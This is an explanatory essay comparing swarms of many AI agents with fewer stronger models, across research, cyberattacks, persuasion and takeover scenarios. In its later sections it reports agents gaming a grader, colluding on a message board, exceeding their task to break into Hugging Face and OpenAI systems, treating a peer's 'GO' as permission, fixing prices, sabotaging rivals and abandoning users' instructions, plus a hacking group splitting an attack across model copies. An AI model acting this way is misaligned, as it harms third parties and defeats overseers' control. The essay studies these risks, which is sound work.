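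Letting agents choose where to search was still useful. Some built their own tools and specialised in one kind of flaw, and Anthropic expects this sort of cooperation to eventually outperform uncoordinated searching. An operator could also let independent agents choose where to search, but without a forum they might all pick the same easy targets.

Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, but those 12 are more than half of the 21 that the independent agents found. If those 21 were a fair sample of the flaws in the core code, the swarm had found about 57% of a total of roughly 230. The true total is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to notice the same things. Having so many flaws left would help explain why the swarm kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate.

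A swarm of Opus 4.8, a weaker model, searched the same projects with the same number of agents and the same forum. It found 41 flaws, while Mythos found 266, about 6.5 times as many. If the number of flaws found rose in proportion to the number of agents, Opus would need about 290 agents to match Mythos. The larger swarm could still be cheaper if an Opus agent cost less than about 15% as much to run as a Mythos agent. However, we can't tell from these totals whether Opus is capable of finding that many flaws.

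### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that, under the equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. The question of whether this is possible, known as the Navier–Stokes problem, had puzzled mathematicians for about 90 years. It was one of six Millennium Prize Problems still open, each with a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

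OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents in the run used an unreleased model, still in training, that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, OpenAI set them to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, in groups whose members could message each other. Nobody knew which answer to the Navier–Stokes problem was right, so some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it can break down.

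In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, later collected the most useful ideas from each, and passed them on in new instructions. It also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model during the run.

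A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this guidance found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in about a century of continuous work. A hundred agents would have needed a year to do the same, even if they lost no time to coordination. The swarm's size was therefore very useful for getting the result quickly. It also let OpenAI pursue opposite answers at the same time.

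The model's strength seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of copies. OpenAI launched the effort partly because the new model had performed so much better on its tests, and a hundred copies were enough to solve the Euler problem. More than half of the effort's 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI reported solving only one of them, the Euler problem. This isn't a fair test of the others, because OpenAI moved agents off them early.

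The same money could have bought a much larger swarm of a weaker model. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At Opus 5.5's list price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $2.6 million, which would buy almost 870 billion output tokens from Ergo. OpenAI reported no run on Navier–Stokes with a weaker model or with fewer agents, so its result can't show whether the extra tokens would have made up for the weaker model's lower ability.

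The credit is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, had solved a related Euler problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reported his allegation that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they published it.

### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents had to rewrite a simplified version of the proof in Lean, filling in every step that human mathematicians leave out. The job suited a swarm well because the central ideas were already known and Lean could check each piece automatically.

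Anthropic published the first complete version in September and a second in November. Martin and his colleagues call the second run a toy experiment, meant to test whether a team could reproduce the result with general-purpose tools.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
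| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Shared map of theorems, some direction from a researcher | Lead agent and shared database |
| Material from the earlier proof | None | List of 60 statements to prove, 47 proved lemmas |

Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts supplied only about 7% of the lines in the finished proof, excluding automatically generated text. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that links each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group, explains that agents could see which pieces were ready to work on and could search for existing results instead of proving them again.

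The agents also checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports about 2,100 proved theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The finished proof used 29,511. Progress therefore sped up during the run, although the count is only a rough measure because theorems vary in difficulty. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

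The November run was about nine times as fast, but not only because it used a thousand agents. It used two billion tokens instead of six billion, which could account for a threefold speed-up. Sharing a job among more agents doesn't reduce the total amount of work, so this drop probably came from the newer model, the supplied material or better organisation. The other threefold speed-up came from the agents together generating about 70 million tokens per hour instead of 23 million.

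The November team had at least ten times as many agents but did not produce ten times the output, and each agent wrote far less per hour than before. Some agents may have been waiting for others to prove a lemma or for Lean to check their work. The model may also have generated text more slowly.

The material supplied to the agents makes the comparison even harder. They received the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions these used, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Finding good milestones is difficult to divide among agents, and these agents started with part of that planning already done.

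Even so, the November run shows that the practical limits on a swarm can change quickly. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs of that size ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. Martin and his colleagues gave each agent its own small virtual machine, along with a database for claiming tasks and sharing notes. One lead agent could then direct 999 helpers.

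In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The result is much smaller than Fermat's Last Theorem, but it suggests that small groups with modest budgets can formalise serious mathematics if they organise the work well.

### The case for many automated researchers

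A swarm that can do mathematics may also be able to do AI research, and then its size could affect how fast AI improves. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, traces the best-known version of this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In that version, the smarter AI becomes, the faster it can make itself smarter, until progress becomes explosive.

In most economic models of an intelligence explosion, much of the acceleration comes from running more AIs. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these researchers find still better algorithms. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Eth and Davidson (2025) assumed full automation and worked out when this loop would lead to an explosion.

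Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much more research each improvement needs than the last. In an invented example, AI researchers take 12 months to make their algorithms twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. New ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, but twice as many researchers finish it in nine months. The one after that takes less than seven, and if the pattern continued, the number of doublings would grow without limit within four years. If each doubling instead needed 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second would take 15 months and progress would slow down.

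Economists look to history to judge which case is more realistic. If algorithms have improved faster than the effort to improve them has grown, returns to research may be high enough for an explosion. This argument is reasonable as long as more researchers can still work productively at once.

### Naam's doubts about ability

Naam accepts that swarms are faster but doubts that they are much more capable. He reads the experiments so far as showing that adding agents helps much less with harder problems, and that the gains shrink quickly or may stop altogether. He finds it hard to believe that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing up those problems. He argues that models predicting an explosion rely on far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have shown.

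A month earlier, Naam (2026) had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that today's feedback loop is probably too weak for AI to improve itself all the way to superintelligence. As one example, he noted that each OpenAI researcher's token use had grown 124-fold, while the number of experiments each one ran had risen by only about 60%. This is good evidence that more AI activity doesn't bring an equal increase in research. It is weaker evidence about swarms, because a shortage of chips for experiments could produce the same figures even if the agents worked together well.

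The large runs mostly fit Naam's view. A thousand agents reproduced a known proof faster, and the strength of the model made a large difference in the search for software flaws. The Navier–Stokes result is the hardest to reconcile with his view, because the swarm solved an extremely difficult problem. But that swarm used a new model, and Naam doubts how much can be gained by running more copies of an existing one. He also acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns from adding copies could change.

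Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument matters when the underlying models are still improving so steadily. That is a fair point for someone forecasting AI progress, but the argument matters a lot to someone deciding whether to spend a budget on more copies or on a better model.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

The economist Phil Trammell makes a more general objection. If a factory doubles its workers, machines and materials, it can produce at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Research is different because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine their results.

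Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models overlook this limit. The models allow for diminishing returns, so doubling the researchers might speed up progress by only 60%. But they assume that every further doubling brings the same 60%, however many researchers there already are. In the invented example above, each step needs 50% more research than the last, so a 60% gain would keep progress accelerating. If the gain eventually fell below 50%, each step would take longer than the one before.

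Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a similar limit. Some experiments have steps that must happen in order, as in Amdahl's law. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI agents should find this easier than people do, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records directly. He expects that to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, but not an unlimited one.

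What happens after that depends on how quickly people and AI improve the tools for dividing and combining research, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. He describes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What follows from automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort grows | An explosion, as in the standard models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort grows | A slower explosion |
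| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no endless acceleration |

With two parallelization technologies, Prove2Me and the thousand-agent database, Anthropic went from failed attempts to a working team of 1,000 agents in a few months, so rapid improvement is possible. But formalising a known proof is unusually easy to divide among agents. Kim and colleagues found that using teams greatly improved performance on tasks that split into parallel parts but reduced it on sequential tasks, and AI research contains both kinds.

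*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much of the work is sequential. Chai used patterns from two real searches to simulate swarms searching for better ways to train a model. A typical simulated search has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and each step builds on at least one from the layer above. Deeper steps take up to ten times as long and are less likely to bring an improvement.

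The layer sizes and times in the simulation imply that one agent would need about 33 times as long to do every step as to follow a single chain from top to bottom. A swarm of any size could therefore complete the whole search at most about 33 times as fast as one agent. In the two real searches, the best training recipe lay more than 90% of the way down, so a search that stopped early would probably have missed it. A larger research programme could run many such searches at once, but each would still take time.

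### Progress from better judgement

Trammell doesn't claim that these limits will prevent an explosion, since AI researchers could also become more intelligent or more varied in how they think. But he considers their current similarity a severe limitation, because a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

*TasteVal* (2026) argues that rapid progress could come from better judgement instead of more researchers. It compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, including the ability to choose experiments worth running. A developer whose AI makes better choices gets more progress from the same chips.

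The study then puts its measurements into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development. Under an earlier estimate of how quickly taste improves as models become more capable, 51% of simulations produced an explosion driven by better taste alone, in which each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last. *TasteVal* found that taste improves faster than that, and using its figure raised the share to 88%. Both percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including some about parts of research taste that the study didn't measure, so they aren't direct evidence that an explosion is likely.

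Even if this forecast is right, it doesn't show that more copies can replace ability, because a developer would need more capable models to get the benefit. Running more copies doesn't raise the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes from how much work AI does with each unit of computation.

### The experiment Trammell proposes

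Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined research problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size the extra agents begin to repeat one another's work or spend too much time coordinating, and whether better tools change that size.

The fixed time is important because research usually slows down as people use up the easy ideas, and that slowdown can look like a limit on how many researchers can work together. Comparing groups that start from the same point and stop after the same time would make it easier to tell the two apart.

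Trammell wrote in July that the question had "barely been studied". Three later or related projects cover parts of it:

- *GitSwarm* (2026) had agents share a code repository while they worked for hours on research problems, including one about NanoChat, a small chatbot, with different amounts of resources. It cautions that steady improvement doesn't by itself show how much the agents gained from one another's discoveries.
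- NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a test with groups of 4 to 128 agents, but on a single artificial task instead of a research problem.
- Chai's work varies the size and organisation of swarms, but in a simulation.

A version with two models would directly compare using more agents with using a more capable model. Researchers could give a cheap model and an expensive one the same budgets, ranging from enough for a few agents to enough for thousands. The cheap model's larger swarm might lead at small budgets, then fall behind as its agents began to duplicate each other's work. If it kept pace at every budget, that would be strong evidence against Naam's view.

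## Which dangers grow with the number of copies, and which with the strength of each?

People who want to do harm with AI, like any other buyers, choose between many copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, and most of the arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies. The main difference from attempting a proof is that a victim may notice a failed attack and respond.

### A test for any threat

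Four questions help to show whether more copies or a stronger model would make a threat worse:

- How likely is a single attempt to succeed?
- How many attempts can the attacker make?
- What does a failed attempt cost?
- How easily can the attacker recognise a success?

When failures have few consequences and successes are easy to recognize, running many copies can make up for a low success rate. The solver with a 2% success rate, for example, had an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

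The risk of exposure can remove most of that advantage. Suppose an attacker makes repeated attempts. Each succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *q* of alerting the victim and ending the campaign. The chance of ever succeeding is then *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*). If *q* is 10%, an attacker with a 2% success rate per attempt gets in only 17% of the time, however many copies it runs, while one with a 50% success rate gets in 91% of the time.

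An attacker might avoid this limit by making all the attempts at once, before anyone can react, or by spreading them over victims who don't warn one another. A hundred simultaneous attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, would again have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, but they would also be easier to notice.

The table applies the four questions to several threats. The answers are rough judgements rather than measurements.

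| Threat | Chance per attempt | Possible attempts | Cost of a failure | Recognising success | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at many poorly defended companies | Low to moderate | Very many | Small | Easy | Copies |
| A break-in at one well-defended company | Close to zero for a weak model | Few, once defenders react | High | Easy | Strength |
| Mass persuasion | A tiny effect per message | Very many | A lost account | Hard | Copies, up to a point |
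| Harm that needs physical work | Low without expertise | Few | Materials, months of work, perhaps arrest | Often slow | Strength, plus people and equipment |

### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

The best evidence on strength comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models on simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in some earlier networks, but not in this one.

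Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its networks before.

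Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%. Sol's failures don't rule out occasional success, because a model that fails 12 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 22%. A model that succeeded 5% of the time would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of getting in at least once. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The test therefore shows a very large gain from strength, but it can't show that a thousand copies of Sol would also have failed.

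The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login details. But the models couldn't use the internet, which probably made the job harder.

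There was no security team to alert, so a failed step did little more than delay the models. On a real network it could end the attack, and the stronger model may have less of an advantage there. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The institute's result may differ because it used different targets and its models had a head start.

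Repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's lack of strength if it already succeeds occasionally. *The Last Ones*, an easier network the institute built earlier, takes 32 steps to break into. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. Two or three attempts with the older version would have been about as good as one with the newer. On a second network, which imitated an industrial control system, the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had succeeded there, so nobody knows how many attempts one would have needed, or whether any number would have been enough.

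### Swarms that imitate public opinion

In persuasion, no single message has to succeed, because small effects on many people add up. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that this makes large numbers of agents dangerous. The swarms they describe would keep the same identities over time, vary their wording while pursuing shared goals, adapt to people's reactions and work across several platforms with little human oversight.

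The paper mixes findings with forecasts, and its authors call the routes from swarms to political harm "conditional claims".

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of a Russian agency's posts in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout | Measured |
| Language models can change deep-seated beliefs | Measured in laboratories |
| People rate some AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those that people wrote | Measured |
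| Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Documented, without a measured effect on votes |
| A pro-Kremlin network copied articles across hundreds of websites to get them into AI training data | Copying documented, purpose inferred |
| One operator could run thousands of convincing personas and test millions of small variations in their messages | Forecast |
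| Fake agreement could shift public opinion, drive critics out of public life or prepare people to accept postponed elections | Forecast |

The Russian campaign is the only case in the table where researchers measured the political effect of a large operation, and they found none. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the lack of effect partly to the cost and slow pace of human operators, two limits that AI would remove. They add that the agency wanted to spread distrust as well as change votes. But the campaign reached few people, and a thousand extra accounts wouldn't help if the same 1% of users saw most of their posts.

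A swarm's operator would also find it hard to tell which messages persuade people. Agents can count likes and replies, but they can't see whether a reader later votes differently. Millions of small tests might therefore produce messages that attract attention without changing anyone's mind.

Fake agreement is the more worrying possibility, because people reasonably give more weight to a view that many others seem to have reached separately. A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions are closer to one independent opinion than to a thousand, but a reader who sees a thousand different names and writing styles can't know that. Copies make poor voters because they share errors, but this doesn't hinder an operator who only wants them to look like a crowd.

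Persuasion still requires some ability. Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to detect because they posted the same text at the same time, while a better model can give each account its own vocabulary and habits. Once a model is good enough to pass as a person, extra copies probably matter more than extra ability, until there are no new people to reach or the platform detects the accounts.

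### Harms that need physical work

Copies of a model help much less when somebody has to obtain materials, build equipment or carry out laboratory work. If physical work takes up nine-tenths of a project's time, then by Amdahl's law even unlimited copies that did the rest instantly would make the project only 1.11 times as fast. Each failure uses up materials and weeks of someone's time, and a suspicious purchase may attract the police. Without a test that others would notice, it may also be hard to tell whether the product works.

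A stronger model could help more by giving better advice and preventing failures, but it would still be limited by what its user can do by hand. Many copies could weaken this limit if they could recruit people, since a thousand copies can deal with a thousand potential helpers at once. More widespread use of robots would also weaken it.

### Open-weight models

A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to approved security users. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this control, because anyone can then run as many copies as their chips can handle, and the developer can't take the weights back.

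Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that open-weight models rely on their training to refuse harmful requests and remain highly vulnerable to misuse.

Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, and the gap can be wider on long tasks. In Amazon's tests, for example, Ergo trailed Opus 5.5 by twice as much on very long tasks as on ordinary ones. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so open-weight models may lag further behind in serious attacks than their scores on short tasks suggest.

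That protection is temporary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable ability. When they do, people will be able to run as many copies of such models as they can afford.

Attempts are also getting cheaper. At the median costs on Zero Energy, the same money buys about 2.6 times as many runs with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra. If an open-weight model could do the same work at the same price, $168,000 would pay for roughly a thousand attempts, each against a different network.

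### Could ordinary copies overpower people?

The threats so far involve a person with harmful aims. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who led AI strategy at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered what might happen if AI systems had such aims themselves. He described how they might take control without being cleverer than humans. He wrote that if systems with human-like skills wanted to disempower humanity, and there were as many of them as people, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

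The argument depends on AI's ability to copy itself quickly, which Karnofsky singles out as the crucial ability on his blog, Cold Takes. Raising and educating a person takes about two decades, while a computer can start a new copy of a trained model almost at once. The conclusion about what such a population could do is also conditional on something directing it towards that goal, and the argument includes no estimate of how likely that is.

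One objection is that hundreds of millions of new workers would be very hard to organise. Anthropic's groups of 80 agents could barely build a game together, and a conspiracy would also have to avoid detection. Better tools may overcome this, as they did when Anthropic went from 100 agents to 1,000. Copies of one model also have an advantage over human conspirators, because a plan that attracts one copy is likely to attract the others.

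The copies would also depend on chips and electricity that people control. If they were confined to data centres, they couldn't do the physical work that helps keep a society running, so they would have less power than the same number of people. This objection weakens as companies and governments hand over more of their work to AI, because switching off the copies would then stop that work too.

Another objection is that Karnofsky's conclusion may hold with far fewer copies. A few thousand copies with access to the right systems might do more damage than a billion without it, in which case the number of copies is a poor measure of the danger.

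### Could general ability first appear in a group?

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do most intellectual work, may first appear in a group of agents that each have only some of the necessary skills. Researchers usually imagine AGI as a single system. In a group, one agent might be good at finding documents, another at analysing figures and a third at writing software, so that together they could do a job that none could do alone.

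If this happens, developers who test each model separately could miss it. Anderson points out that the safety documents developers publish with new models contain very few tests of groups.

The experiments on teams give the argument only limited support. Kim and colleagues' teams did no better on average than single agents, and a weak lead agent made a strong team much worse. A group of weaker agents may therefore need a strong generalist to lead it, and once such a generalist exists, a single copy of it may be able to do much of the work.

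But nearly all these teams were small and worked for a few hours at most. They also consisted mainly of general-purpose models, while Tomašev and colleagues imagine specialists with different skills. Nobody has tested a large economy of such agents, and it could behave differently.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026, many agents acted together without being asked to. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well several models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without access to the internet. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitors it used elsewhere to check models' reasoning.

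The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Agents that were stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. One found a way to leave messages that other agents could read, and on July 8 it asked for help. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with another research group, Redwood Research.

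*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out within four hours how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it.

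That search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find earlier test runs. About 700 agents took part in the attack, gaining control of servers and obtaining some private data and login details. Other agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems before its security team noticed on July 19. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader never ran the check they were trying to defeat.

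Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events and that the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

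### What the message board added

The board let agents divide the work and build on one another's discoveries. On July 10, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and shared them. Early the next day, the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems. Another agent confirmed it, and hundreds dropped other projects to exploit it. A third agent gained deeper access that afternoon.

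Some agents became managers. One sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. The agents also agreed on words for telling others to wait or stop.

The board also allowed experiments that no agent could have benefited from alone. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, so that the others could learn how the system responded. A single agent that ended its run wouldn't have been there to use the result.

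METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run, but cautioned that confirming this would take further experiments. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader, and METR couldn't determine how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents also interfered with one another's work. One complained on the board that another group's programs were blocking it and that the other group had ignored its requests to pause.

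Without a comparison run, nobody can say what the same number of separate agents would have achieved with the same tokens. That comparison matters because, in Anthropic's 45-agent search for software flaws, most of the swarm's apparent advantage disappeared after adjusting for tokens and search area. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where attackers acting in parallel can do more before defenders respond.

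On the four questions, the conditions strongly favoured using many agents. The agents could make thousands of attempts, failures had almost no consequences for them, and they could easily tell whether a login had worked. Strength mattered too, because the agents discovered several previously unknown security flaws. Most of them ran an unreleased model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed on Zero Energy. Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the activity. The targets were too different for a direct comparison, but a model's failure on a test it takes alone clearly doesn't set a firm limit on what a large group of similar agents can do.

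### How the group changed its members

The board affected what agents were willing to do as well as what they could do. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined because the results might help their peers. METR looked at 533 agents that had spent several hours on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon took part.

In one case, an agent hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

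Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI later found that attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' version uses. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often released models would behave this way.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's lessons

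Anderson wrote for the foundation in August that the main lesson from this and two other incidents is that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group. In 2025, a hacking group had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then gave each piece to a different copy, so no copy saw enough to recognise the attack. He also cites research by Shen and others in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

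Anderson also warns that copies are likely to misbehave at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. If their failures are independent, one agent misbehaves per day on average, and the chance of ten or more misbehaving on the same day is about one in nine million. If the same message or document triggers the failure in all of them, all 1,000 misbehave together about once every three years. The average is the same in both cases, but a company that could contain one misbehaving agent might be unable to contain a thousand.

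This danger grows with the number of copies even if the model never gets stronger. It also doesn't require a secret long-term goal, since OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test.

Anderson's claim that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members is more speculative. He reasons that an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and so to recruit others. The agents did start cooperating when they got stuck, but he acknowledges that the group kept its modest goal of passing the evaluation.

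His last lesson concerns training. Developers want agents that cooperate well, because large jobs need teams. But OpenAI believes training its agents to work for a lead agent made them too ready to defer to others. Training agents to resist manipulation is also risky. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents and to run a business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

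## How should oversight of a swarm differ from oversight of one strong system?

Anderson warns that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group, which implies that tests of single copies will miss some failures. Experiments on groups have found several such failures.

### Collusion, conformity and conflict

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on how copies of its models treat one another. In one experiment, three to eight agents competed as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. Sellers in this position should undercut one another until the price is close to what they paid. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

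Testing one copy alone can't reveal collusion, because it has no other agents to collude with. Agents could also collude without sending messages, so an overseer can't rely on reading their messages and would have to watch the prices.

Copies also tend to make the same choice at the same time. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded the system with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Frequent requests are a sensible tactic for one agent and fail only because every other copy does the same.

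A group can also settle on a wrong answer that a single agent would have avoided. In the hidden profile test described earlier, most groups of four stuck with the option that their shared facts favoured, although one agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Making agents trust one another more could create a different problem. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. No general level of trust works for both tests, because a good team member has to believe a lone dissenter in the first and distrust one in the second.

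The agents behaved worst in the experiment on conflict. Anthropic told each of three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, without mentioning the other two copies. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

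Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had already won by force. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. A contest is much better than sabotage, but the agents made a decision that their users should have made.

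These situations were built to cause trouble, so they can't show how often trouble occurs in ordinary use. The conflict experiment was at least inspired by something Anthropic had seen in a real deployment.

### When safety is nobody's job

Agents can behave worse as a team than alone, even when they share a goal and have no rivals. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one setup, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all copies of the same model.

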